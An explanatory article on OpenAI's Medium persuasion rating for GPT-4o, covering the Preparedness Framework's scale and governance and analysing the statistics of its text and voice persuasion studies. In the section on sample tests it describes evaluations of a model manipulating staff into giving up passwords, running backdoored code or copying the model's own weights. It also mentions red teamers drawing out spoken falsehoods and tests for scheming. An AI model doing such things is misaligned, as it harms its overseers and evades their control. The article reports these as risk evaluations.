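# OpenAI's Medium persuasion rating for GPT-4o in the August 2024 system card

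## What did OpenAI mean by a persuasion risk, and how was it scored?

In the *GPT-4o System Card* of 8 August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline Medium risk for persuasion and a Low risk for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The model's text scored just above the cut-off between Low and Medium, while its voice scored Low. OpenAI bases a model's overall rating on its highest category rating, so the persuasion rating alone made GPT-4o a Medium risk overall.

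OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It is a single neural network that takes in text, images, audio and video, and produces text, images and audio. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), ChatGPT's voice feature had previously used one model to transcribe the user's words, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. This process lost tone of voice and background noise, and users waited an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. It could try to persuade people through speech as well as text, and OpenAI tested the two separately.

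A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests, limits and safeguards. It often covers more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, also covered usage policies and monitoring for abuse. It included a passage on persuasion but no rating, and OpenAI did not yet have a scale for rating such findings. OpenAI cited research in which political appeals by GPT-3, an older model, worked nearly as well as appeals by human writers, and it expected GPT-4 to do better. Its red teamers, experts who probed the model for dangerous behaviour, thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor.

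### How persuasion came to count as a catastrophic risk

OpenAI began work on a scale in October 2023, when it set up a Preparedness team under the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. The company's announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, listed "individualized persuasion" first among the dangers, ahead of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Madry also listed it first in his testimony to a US Senate forum on 6 December, the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on Twitter that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

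The new team also ran a public contest for ideas about how people might misuse AI catastrophically. OpenAI later wrote that roughly 70% of entrants stressed that its models could make malicious actors more persuasive, and that they described online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. The responses suggest that OpenAI was not alone in ranking persuasion among the top risks, but they aren't evidence of what any model could do.

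In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) described his team's concern as "bad people doing bad things with AI" and left AI systems that harm people of their own accord to another team, Superalignment. So the typical persuasion risk was a propagandist or swindler using a model, though not all of the sample tests below fit this division.

### The Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy for scoring catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. The policy tracks four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was almost certainly incomplete. It also included tests of deception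 and of social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or information, under persuasion.

Each category has four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, which are defined separately for that category. In cybersecurity, Medium means that a model makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by doubling their speed. In CBRN, it means that a model meaningfully helps people who are already experts. A Medium rating has the same consequences in persuasion as in cybersecurity, but the two ratings are otherwise hardly comparable because the categories have no common unit.

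OpenAI gives a model two scores in every category and records them in a table called a scorecard. The pre-mitigation score is the risk level before OpenAI adds safeguards such as refusals and filters. Testers look for the worst case they know how to produce by writing prompts for the purpose and fine-tuning (further training) versions of the model for the particular misuse. OpenAI uses this score to determine how well it must guard the model and how much risk the safeguards must remove. The post-mitigation score comes from the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI uses it to determine whether it may release the model.

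### The persuasion scale

OpenAI defined the persuasion category as the risk that model-generated content convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. The content may be static, like an article, or interactive, like a chat.

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Poor articles are already everywhere and have little effect, so a cheap supply of them changes almost nothing |
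| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or as a one-to-one conversation with a random person | The model becomes a significant aid to slanted journalism, voter-turnout drives, and ordinary scams and phishing, much as if the user had hired a big, cheap staff of middling skill |
| High | Persuade as well, on empirical evidence, as a "country-wide change agent" | The model could have dramatic effects on elections and democracy |
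| Critical | Get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own natural interest | This is superhuman persuasion, a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI measured a model's persuasive capability by the level of human persuasion that the model could turn into a commodity. Strong persuasion, such as a grassroots conversation between two people or a highly polished podcast (both OpenAI's examples), used to be rare because it took so much human effort. A model could produce everything up to its own level at almost no cost. If a campaign wanted a ten-minute conversation with each of a million voters, human canvassers would need about 167,000 hours for the talking alone, which is more than eighty people working full time for a year. With a model, the campaign would pay for computing time instead.

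A model can be rated a Medium risk without being more persuasive than an ordinary person. At Medium, persuasive content becomes cheaper and more plentiful. So a finding that GPT-4o was no more persuasive than people would not by itself put it at Low.

The High and Critical levels are harder to make sense of than Medium. An experiment for Medium could show one group a human op-ed and another group a model's, then compare how far opinions move. It is much less clear what the same experiment would be for High, where the comparison is with a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define. It presumably means a person or a movement, whose influence depends on reputation, money and followers as well as on what they say. Critical involves no comparison with humans, and depends instead on whether a model can get almost everyone to act against their own interest. Because the three levels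 measure different things, a model could improve a lot on one without improving on the others.

The Medium rating is hard to apply. An op-ed and a conversation with a stranger may not be equally persuasive, so a model could match one but not the other. OpenAI also did not define "comparable" numerically.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI policy, had trouble with the same parts of the policy when he reviewed it in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he called "country-wide change agent" an odd term and took it to mean the people and groups who succeed in persuading others at scale. He found the levels "far too vague" and asked how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions, to move from Medium to High. He also asked what would happen to a model that wrote only as well as a typical op-ed but could tailor each piece to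 its reader. The category's name had included "individualized" in October, and it still did in Madry's Senate statement of 6 December. In the policy OpenAI published twelve days later, the category is just "persuasion", and none of the four definitions mentions tailoring.

Mowshowitz placed GPT-4 at "Low, maybe a 1.5", on a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. OpenAI's remarks in March 2023 suggest a somewhat higher rating. If GPT-3 could already write political appeals nearly as effective as human ones, and GPT-4 was better, then GPT-4 should have been rated Medium or close to it. Either rating is defensible, because the definitions were loose enough that the same model could be rated Low or Medium. GPT-4o's text later "marginally" crossed the line between the two.

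### What each level requires

OpenAI tied the levels to three rules, which it called safety baselines. It may deploy a model only if the post-mitigation score is Medium or below, and may develop the model further only if that score is High or below. If the pre-mitigation score reaches High in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must tighten its security to prevent theft of the model. Theft would undermine the first two rules, because a thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without filters.

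OpenAI may release a model rated Low or Medium for persuasion. If a model is rated High before mitigation, the company must harden its security and withhold release until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium; limiting release to trusted users might count as a safeguard. If a model is rated Critical before mitigation, safeguards must bring the rating down to High before development may continue, except for work that makes the model safer. OpenAI said it would also need dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to.

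A model that moves from Low to Medium therefore faces no new restriction on release, security or further training. When OpenAI rewrote the policy in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it dropped both levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Mowshowitz regretted this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He granted that the levels could be called non-functional, but he thought they had helped people think about what different models could do.

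A Medium score permits release, but this is less reassuring than it may sound because Medium covers everything up to the edge of High. Mowshowitz mostly accepted the release of a model that, like GPT-4o, only just reaches Medium, but not of any model that merely stays under High in the company's own tests. He worried that a developer might tune a model until it technically passed, and so release what he would number a 2.9.

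Mowshowitz doubted that the safeguards suited persuasion. He thought restricting a dangerous model to trusted users might be enough for CBRN risks, but would work for persuasion only if there were very few users and the model was strictly isolated. A model rated Critical for persuasion would be a danger inside the company even before release, because the staff who test it have to read what it writes. He concluded that no interaction with such a model would be safe and urged OpenAI to delete it. OpenAI's rules allow the company to keep the model, and to continue developing it if safeguards lower its score to High.

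### Who decides

Four groups share the work of assessing risk and deciding how to respond. The Preparedness team runs the tests, updates the scorecard and sends a monthly report to the others. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a risk level and a course of action. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, makes the decision. The board of directors receives the documents and can reverse the decision.

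OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical case of High persuasion. The Preparedness team reports that a newly trained model has reached High before mitigation. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which halts deployment and requires the company to protect the model from theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes safeguards, the group agrees, the leadership approves and the board lets the decision stand. Further testing shows that the safeguards keep the model at Medium. A qualified outside auditor, if OpenAI can find one, confirms the result, and the company then releases the model. Everyone agrees at each step, so the example gives little indication of how OpenAI would handle disagreement.

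The advisory group has little formal power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair after consulting the board, and can make decisions without the group. The company said that the group cannot "filibuster". Madry said it would include people from product and research as well as the safety teams. An audience member objected that a panel made up only of OpenAI employees has an obvious selection bias. Madry replied that the group existed to guide internal decisions and could draw on outside advice, but he conceded that people with similar experience are prone to groupthink.

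Mowshowitz was glad that the board could overrule the leadership, but he objected that no one further down could stop a release. The procedure is the same for a decision to go ahead and a decision to halt, and he would have required all four bodies to approve anything risky. He compared the arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers could advise against flying but had no veto.

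### The sample tests

OpenAI called the levels from Medium to Critical "speculative", because the empirical study of catastrophic risk from AI had barely begun, and it promised to refine them. For the details of testing, it gave only samples, which it labelled as illustrations. Most of them have the letter X in place of a result or cut-off.

There are nine samples for persuasion. Two measure how far people's views on a political issue shift, one after they read articles by the model and the other after a long acquaintance with a digital "friend", each against a human comparison. Six measure what people do. Two of these test whether people give to charity after reading the model's appeal or install a browser extension, and another tests whether a biology laboratory approves a subtly dangerous research proposal. The other three test whether employees enter their passwords on a fake login page,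 run code in which the model has hidden a back door, or copy the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to a new location. The weights test goes well beyond Madry's bad people with AI tools, since the model itself does the manipulating and OpenAI's staff are the targets. The ninth sample is a count of how many users turn to OpenAI's models for political persuasion.

The samples also make the definition of Medium less clear. The scale defines a Medium model as one that persuades about as well as typical human content. But in the sample results for a Medium model, the articles and the digital friend both shift political beliefs significantly more than their human counterparts do, while the appeals for donations do no better than human ones. A reader could fairly conclude that Medium begins where a model matches people, or where it beats them at some tasks but not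 others. The choice between these readings could decide the rating of a model near the boundary.

In the same illustration, safeguards bring persuasion down from Medium to Low, but Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He argued that if the safeguard is refusing political requests, the model is still just as persuasive on every other subject. A request for help raising money or promoting a browser extension may be innocent or malicious, and the model may have no way to tell. He suggested testing with plainly harmless goals, such as getting people to keep a gratitude journal, since a model that can do that can presumably also sell them products.

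He most wanted a number, so that one could call a model "a 2.6 on the persuasion scale", and he graded the persuasion section "incomplete" until OpenAI specified it better. By the time OpenAI rated GPT-4o, it had partly done so. It classified the model's text and voice using pre-registered thresholds, which are cut-offs that researchers fix before they see the data so that they cannot move them to suit the result.

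## What did the experiment on GPT-4o's text find?

OpenAI found that GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but did better in three of twelve instances. OpenAI described the experiment in three sentences and a bar chart, and did not say what the twelve instances were or how much better GPT-4o had to do for an instance to count. Depending on those details, three out of twelve could be a weak result for the model or a fairly impressive one.

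### The design

OpenAI measured how far three kinds of text moved participants' opinions on selected political topics: articles by GPT-4o, conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot, and articles by professional human writers. It then compared these effect sizes, using the professionals' articles as the human baseline.

The two sets of articles are fairly simple to compare because only the author differs. A comparison between the chatbot and a human article is harder to interpret because the format differs too. OpenAI described no human conversations in the text study, though it added them when it tested voice. The format can matter a good deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.94 percentage points. A chatbot could therefore outperform a professional's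 article even if the professional would have been more persuasive in conversation.

The mismatch matters less to someone worried about misuse, because a propagandist choosing between a columnist and a chatbot wants whichever changes more minds, whether through its arguments or its format. But the mismatch does matter to anyone who wants to know whether GPT-4o writes more persuasively than people do.

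The text study probably measured only the immediate effect. OpenAI wrote that it "updated the study methodology" for the voice study to measure party preferences and check a week later whether the effect had lasted. It reported no follow-up for text.

### The twelve instances

The web version of the card charts the text results in four panels, one each for abortion, the minimum wage, immigration and the aggregate. Each panel has six bars, three labeled "liberal" and three labeled "conservative". OpenAI did not list the twelve instances, but each set of three bars probably represents the human article, the GPT-4o article and the GPT-4o chatbot. If so, each topic has four comparisons between GPT-4o and a human article, two under each label, and the three topics together would account for the twelve instances.

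This is an inference, but the obvious other ways of counting give the wrong total. Including the aggregate panel would make sixteen comparisons, and counting every bar in the three topic panels would make eighteen. Some press coverage took the instances to be individual pieces of writing. The Verge, as excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk*, reported that some of GPT-4o's "writing samples" could sway readers more than human text. But OpenAI wrote of "interventions", a word it used for chatbots as well as articles, so an instance is more likely to be a comparison between groups of participants than a single sample.

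The labels are ambiguous too. "Liberal" and "conservative" could refer to the side that the article or chatbot argued for, or to the politics of the people being persuaded. Both readings give twelve comparisons, but under the first, a win labelled "conservative" would mean that GPT-4o argued the conservative position better than a professional did. Under the second, it would mean that GPT-4o was better at persuading conservatives, perhaps of a liberal position. The chart's title also calls the outcome "hypothetical political topic opinions". The three topics are real, so OpenAI may have asked about invented policies, or about how participants would vote if they had the chance.

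OpenAI's write-up gives no effect sizes for the text study (the percentages in the persuasion section are all from the voice study). It also doesn't identify the three comparisons GPT-4o won, which affects how to interpret them. If all three involved the chatbot, they could reflect the advantage of conversation over reading. If all three involved articles, GPT-4o would have beaten professional writers in half of the six article comparisons. If two came from the same half of the same panel, one weak human article could account for both.

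### No advantage in aggregate

The aggregate result limits how well GPT-4o can have done in the nine comparisons it didn't win. If the aggregate is a simple average over all twelve comparisons, and GPT-4o's average effect was no larger than the human one, then its average deficit in those nine must be at least a third of its average lead in the three it won. For example, if it won the three by an average of six percentage points, it must have trailed by an average of at least two points in the other nine.

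But "not more persuasive" may mean only that any lead GPT-4o had was too small to distinguish from chance, which is how researchers often use such words. GPT-4o could have been slightly ahead of the human articles in aggregate, level with them, or behind them. OpenAI's chart also splits the aggregate into liberal and conservative halves, so there may have been several aggregate comparisons.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #77: A Few Upgrades* (2024), summarised the persuasion tests as finding both text and voice less effective than human attempts. For text, OpenAI said only that the model was not more persuasive than professionals. It could still be equally persuasive, which could be enough for a Medium rating.

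### What "exceeded" could mean

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's text "exceeded the human interventions" in the three instances. On the loosest reading, GPT-4o won a comparison whenever its average effect was larger than the human article's, by any amount. If the model and the professionals were equally persuasive, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and GPT-4o would win about six out of twelve. It would win three or fewer about 7% of the time (299 of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve tosses). On this reading, three wins are mild evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than the professionals.

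On a stricter reading, GPT-4o won only when its lead was statistically significant. At a one-sided 5% level, this means a lead so large that chance alone would produce it in one comparison out of twenty. Twelve comparisons between equally persuasive texts would give 0.6 wins on average, and the probability of three or more is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ − 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

Three wins would then be hard to attribute to chance, and GPT-4o probably did beat the professionals on some topics or in some formats. The evidence would be even stronger if OpenAI used the more common two-sided 5% test, because chance would then give GPT-4o a significant lead in only one comparison out of forty. Three or more wins would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

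So the count is evidence against GPT-4o's persuasiveness on the loose reading and evidence for it on the strict one. The rating fits the strict reading somewhat better, since a company would have little reason to single out three wins if chance would produce more. The strict reading also fits OpenAI's earlier illustration of a Medium model, whose articles moved political beliefs *significantly* more than human ones. But the rating doesn't settle which reading is right, because a model that narrowly lost nine comparisons could still be roughly as persuasive as the professionals.

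### The shared baseline

These probabilities assume that the twelve comparisons are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. If the reconstruction above is right, there were only six human results, and OpenAI used each of them twice, once against GPT-4o's article and once against its chatbot. If the human article on immigration was weak, for example, or its readers were hard to persuade, GPT-4o would have been more likely to win both comparisons.

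The size of this effect can be calculated for the loose reading. Suppose that, for a given topic and side, the human article, the GPT-4o article and the chatbot are equally persuasive and OpenAI measured them equally precisely. The human article is then equally likely to come first, second or third, so GPT-4o has a one-in-three chance each of winning no comparisons, one or two. If the comparisons were independent, it would win exactly one comparison half of the time, and none or both a quarter of the time each. Sharing the baseline therefore makes lopsided results more common. Over all six sets, GPT-4o wins three comparisons or fewer in 78 of the 3⁶ = 729 equally likely combinations, or about 11%, compared with 7% for independent comparisons.

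If the groups are the same size and the errors are normally distributed, the two comparisons in each set have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of three or more significant wins under the strict reading also rises, from about 2% to about 3%.

| What counts as a win | Wins expected if GPT-4o and humans are equal | Result | Chance if independent | Chance with shared baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
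| Any larger average effect | 6 | 3 or fewer | 7% | 11% |
| Significant lead, one-sided 5% test | 0.6 | 3 or more | 2% | 3% |
| Significant lead, two-sided 5% test | 0.3 | 3 or more | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The corrected figures are still only a guide. If the same people gave their opinions on all three topics, the comparisons would be related in further ways. OpenAI may also have adjusted its tests for the number of comparisons, as researchers often do to limit false positives. If it did, the three wins would be much less likely to be due to chance. Whether OpenAI made that adjustment matters far more than the shared baseline, which weakens the evidence a little either way.

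### The missing numbers

A reader could settle much of this with the number of participants and a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) for each effect. OpenAI gave neither for the text study, though it said more than 3,800 people took part in the voice study.

The sample size determines how small a difference the experiment could have detected. As an illustration, if OpenAI scored opinions from 0 to 100 and they had a standard deviation of 25 points, then with 200 people in each group GPT-4o would need a measured lead of about 4.1 points over a human article to get a significant result in a one-sided 5% test. With 2,000 people in each group, it would need only 1.3 points. Failing to beat the humans in nine comparisons would be weak evidence against an advantage in the smaller study, because GPT-4o could have a real lead of two or three points and usually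 miss the cut-off. The same nine failures in the larger study would be good evidence that any advantage was slight. The smaller study would also tend to overestimate GPT-4o's lead in the comparisons it won, since only an unusually large measured lead could pass the test.

Confidence intervals would also help readers interpret the aggregate result. OpenAI could have described GPT-4o as "not more persuasive" whether the interval ran from one point behind the human articles to one point ahead, or from eight points behind to eight points ahead. The narrower interval would support the conclusion that GPT-4o and the professionals were about equally persuasive, but the wider one would support hardly any conclusion.

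Other researchers published such figures. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), which appeared two months before the card, compared 24 language models in an experiment with 25,982 people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported an experiment with 5,267 participants that covered two of OpenAI's topics, immigration and the minimum wage, and gave standard errors and p-values for the difference between AI and human persuasion. Readers can use these figures to judge whether a finding of no difference is informative. OpenAI reissued its card as a paper in October 2024 without adding any detail about the method.

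### How hard did OpenAI try to make GPT-4o persuasive?

The 2023 policy told testers to look for the worst case they could produce, so the rating depends on how persuasive they could get the model to be. OpenAI did not publish the prompts for the articles and chatbots. It also did not say how long the articles or conversations were, or whether the chatbot had any information about the person it was talking to. A prompt that describes the reader, supplies good evidence and asks for several drafts may produce a much more persuasive essay on the minimum wage than a prompt that only names the topic.

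Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, raised this problem the day after OpenAI published the card. In a LessWrong post also called *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), he welcomed the publication, but on persuasion he wrote only that it was "unclear whether substantially more powerful scaffolding/prompting is possible". Scaffolding is the software around a model, which might let it look up facts, plan an argument or revise a draft. His point was that readers could not tell how much OpenAI's prompts could be improved, though he did not claim they were poor. If they could be improved a lot, the three-in-twelve result would be a lower bound on what GPT-4o could do.

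Stein-Perlman was more satisfied with the cybersecurity test. He thought its set-up sounded good, although he suspected that better scaffolding might be possible there too. OpenAI had reported that the model could use hacking tools and had up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, but it gave no comparable description of the persuasion test. He also hoped to hear what others thought of the tests' quality, given what OpenAI had published, and how useful it would be for the company to share more.

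OpenAI wrote that it had tried various ways of drawing out the model's capabilities, "including custom training where relevant". One person who replied to his post was therefore not quite right to complain that OpenAI had not mentioned fine-tuning the model for its tests. For biology, OpenAI described a research version of GPT-4o that it had specially trained to answer dangerous questions directly, but it did not say whether it had trained a version to persuade. A propagandist with access to fine-tuning could train a model on successful campaign material, so a test of the ordinary model might miss some of the risk.

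Another reply came from someone who tests models for biological risks and got the most dangerous answers by drawing openly on expert knowledge in a long exchange. The tester argued that a fixed set of questions with an instruction to try hard does not reveal a model's full ability. The same may be true of persuasion. An experienced campaigner could get more out of GPT-4o than a researcher with a standard prompt by rejecting weak arguments, suggesting better ones and choosing the best of twenty drafts.

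The quality of the human articles matters as much as the prompts. Weak articles would make GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was, while excellent ones would make it look safer. "Professional" could describe a columnist at a national newspaper or a freelancer who wrote to order, and OpenAI did not say which. It also did not say whether the writers were trying to persuade their readers or how many articles it used on each topic. If it used only one article for each side of each topic, the study would partly measure the quality of those six articles, and recruiting more participants would not fix that.

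### The unpublished threshold

Researchers who pre-register a study normally write down the outcome, sample size, comparisons and method of analysis in advance, and make the document public. OpenAI said it had pre-registered its thresholds but did not publish or link to a document. Readers therefore can't check whether it set the thresholds beforehand, whether it planned all twelve comparisons from the start, whether it dropped any topics, or what it had decided would count as exceeding a human article.

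OpenAI did not publish the cut-off either. It may have been a number of wins, or a ratio between GPT-4o's average effect and the human one. If the cut-off was three significant wins out of twelve, GPT-4o's text only just met it, and one fewer win would have made the rating Low. If it was a ratio, the three wins might not have affected the rating at all. OpenAI reported the wins and the rating in the same passage, but never said that the wins were the reason for the rating.

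OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum Rémy told The Verge, in a report quoted by beSpacific, that an internal team had created the tests under the Preparedness Framework. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o, but neither repeated the persuasion experiment. METR tested the model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own, and Apollo tested its capacity for scheming against its overseers.

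Stein-Perlman thought the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and called the High ones "alarmingly high". He was right about Medium if the question is only whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o. A reader worried about a more persuasive successor would learn more from how close GPT-4o's text came to High. OpenAI published neither an effect size for the text nor a numerical threshold for High, so readers can't work this out from its report on the experiment.

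## Why was GPT-4o's voice rated lower than its text?

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low because it moved people's party preferences less than human speakers did, both in recorded clips and in live conversation. The model's text, by contrast, beat professional writers in three of twelve comparisons. But the two ratings come from different experiments, so they don't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive in voice than in text.

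### The voice study

More than 3,800 people took part. Some listened to an audio clip, either voiced by GPT-4o or made by a human. Others talked with GPT-4o over several turns, or with another person. OpenAI then measured the effect on their "hypothetical party preferences", presumably meaning the party they would support in an imagined election, and surveyed them again a week later.

The voice study compared AI clips with human clips and AI conversations with human conversations, whereas the text study had no human conversation to compare with its chatbot. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in the voice study to the speaker rather than the format.

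It is less clear what about the speaker made the difference. OpenAI published neither the clips nor the scripts. If the human and the model read the same words, the clips tested only delivery; otherwise they also tested the writing. It is also unclear whether the human speakers were professionals, like the writers in the text study, or ordinary volunteers, and whether participants knew which speakers were artificial. People who recognised a synthetic voice might have discounted what they heard, in which case a more natural voice could be more persuasive with the same arguments.

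### Safe states and the debrief

Every participant lived in a US state with a safe Senate race. OpenAI counted a race as safe if three forecasters, the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball, all rated it "Likely", "Solid" or "Safe". OpenAI gave no reason for limiting the study to these states, but 2024 was an election year, and an experiment that changes party preferences could also change votes.

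Political scientists have the same worry about their own experiments. In *Making a Difference*, Slough (2024) advises researchers to treat fewer voters, work in larger districts and avoid close or unpredictable races, so that an experiment is unlikely to change who wins office. Under American Political Science Association guidance that Slough quotes, a study is a "minimal social risk" if it is too small to alter the result. Of 129 registered experiments that Slough classified, only two discussed this problem in their plans.

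Slough considers the worst case, in which the treatment might change the vote of everyone who receives it. By that standard, the voice study was very unlikely to do harm. If all 3,800 participants had lived in one state with a million voters, and all had switched from one main party to the other, the margin would have moved by 7,600 votes, or 0.76 percentage points. A party with a safe seat normally leads by far more than that. The participants also came from more than one state, and none of the four treatments moved preferences by as much as 9%.

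OpenAI left out contested states as a precaution, so its result may not apply to close races, which a propagandist would care about most. Voters in safe states may be easier to persuade because campaigns spend little there and they have heard fewer political arguments. It's also possible that their loyalties are firmer, which would make them harder to persuade.

After participants finished the second survey, OpenAI played them audio clips that argued for the opposing side, to minimise any lasting influence. Playing the clips earlier would have interfered with the one-week measurement, so participants went a week without hearing them, and anyone who dropped out before the second survey may never have heard them. The study also cannot measure persistence beyond one week, because the opposing clips could have caused any later change.

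### The effect sizes

In its written account, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and that its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. The chart in the web version of the card gives the effects themselves: 5.74%, 8.85%, 6.08% and 7.82%. Which figure belongs to which treatment is an inference from the two ratios, but only one pairing of the four figures reproduces both:

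AI conversation ÷ human conversation = 5.74 ÷ 8.85 ≈ 0.65

AI clip ÷ human clip = 6.08 ÷ 7.82 ≈ 0.78

The one-week figures support the same order. In the text, OpenAI reports 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. These are the first and third numbers in the chart's second set, just as 5.74% and 6.08% are the first and third in its first set.

| Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect after one week | Share of the effect lost |
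|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% | 80% |
| AI clip | 6.08% | −0.72% | All of it (112%) |
| Human clip | 7.82% | 1.19% | 85% |

The humans did about one point better in conversation than in a clip, while GPT-4o did a third of a point worse, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the model doesn't seem to have gained anything from being able to answer its listener, which is surprising because in text it had been much more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

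There are at least two possible reasons, though OpenAI tested neither. OpenAI described its voice models as "deferential", since users can interrupt and take over at any time, and a model that always gives way may never finish an argument. Speech also limits how much a model can say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI lost its lead over elite debaters under a similar limit, when it was held to human message lengths and writing speeds.

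As with the text study, OpenAI gave no confidence intervals. Suppose it divided 3,800 people evenly among the four treatments and an untreated control group, with the 25-point standard deviation used in the text study example. The margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about 2.5 points. The 3.1-point gap between human and AI conversations would then be significant, but the 1.7-point gap between human and AI clips would not. If participants had also stated their preferences beforehand, the margin could be less than half as large, and both gaps would be significant. So the evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than a human is stronger for conversations than for clips.

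### How quickly the effects faded

After a week, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations had fallen from 5.74 points to 0.82, and the effect of its audio clips was −0.72. The negative figure is more likely to be sampling error than a sign that listeners had shifted slightly away from the party the clip supported.

The human effects faded almost as much, by 80% for conversations and 85% for clips. With the 2.5-point margin from the illustration above, none of the four effects at one week would differ significantly from zero, and neither AI effect would differ significantly from the matching human effect.

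The calculation assumes that the people who returned for the second survey had reacted to the treatments much as the other participants had. OpenAI did not report how many returned. If the most easily persuaded participants dropped out, the effects faded less than the table suggests.

The rapid fading is only partly reassuring. If the effect of a GPT-4o conversation shrank at a constant rate, it would halve about every two and a half days, compared with three days for a human conversation. At that rate, a campaign that reached voters two days before an election would still have more than half its effect on polling day. It could also use the model to contact the same voters again cheaply. OpenAI's figures appear to describe a single exposure, so they don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

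Changes in opinion faded more slowly in some later text experiments than in OpenAI's study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Both experiments measured British people's views on policies, while OpenAI measured party preference, so the faster fading in OpenAI's study could come from that difference, from the use of speech, or from something else.

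### Why the ratings cannot be ranked

OpenAI's text and voice tests of GPT-4o measured different outcomes and used different human baselines and methods. The Medium rating for text and the Low rating for voice therefore don't show that GPT-4o persuades better in writing.

OpenAI asked about political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage in the text study, and about parties in the voice study. A longtime supporter of one party may have no firm view on the right minimum wage, so an equally good argument could shift their opinion on the wage much more than their opinion of the party.

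The baseline matters even more, because OpenAI judged the model by comparison with humans. For example, GPT-4o might move opinions by six points in both text and voice, while a professional's article moves them by five and a conversation with a human by nine. The model would then have 120% of the human effect in text and 67% in voice, so it could receive a higher rating for text despite being equally persuasive in both.

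OpenAI also reported twelve comparisons for text but only two ratios for voice, one for clips and one for conversations. If the model and the humans were equally persuasive, twelve independent comparisons would produce at least one significant lead for the model (in a one-sided 5% test) 46% of the time, compared with about 10% for two. GPT-4o therefore had more chances to earn a Medium rating for text, if isolated wins counted towards it.

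OpenAI did not say whether its pre-registered thresholds were the same for text and voice. If the voice threshold was a share of the human effect, and either format could meet it, it must have been higher than 78%. But OpenAI's definition of Medium includes a model comparable to a conversation with a random person, and 65% may or may not count as comparable.

OpenAI found that, in aggregate, neither GPT-4o's text nor its voice was more persuasive than the human material. A direct test of text against voice would have half the participants read a set of GPT-4o's arguments and the other half hear the same arguments, then ask everyone the same questions. Such research is still rare. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) showed that spoken conversations with GPT-4o can shift opinions, but described the evidence comparing voice with text, or with human speakers, as "sparse".

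### The worry about spoken falsehoods

More than 100 outside red teamers, whose fields included persuasion and disinformation, tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. GPT models could already do this in writing, but OpenAI reported that the red teamers were concerned the same material might be more persuasive or harmful in audio, especially if a user told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

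OpenAI responded by citing its persuasion tests, in which text scored no higher than Medium and speech no higher than Low. These results suggest that GPT-4o's voice is generally no more persuasive than a human speaker's. But the tests compared AI speech with human speech, while the red teamers were comparing speech with text. A falsehood could be more convincing in GPT-4o's voice than in text and still be less convincing than it would be from a person.

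The study also measured party preferences, which are a poor guide to whether people believe a false claim. A listener might believe an invented story about a vaccine without changing how they would vote. OpenAI didn't report that any of the clips used an emotive or emphatic delivery. If they were all in the model's normal tone, the study didn't cover the case that worried the red teamers most.

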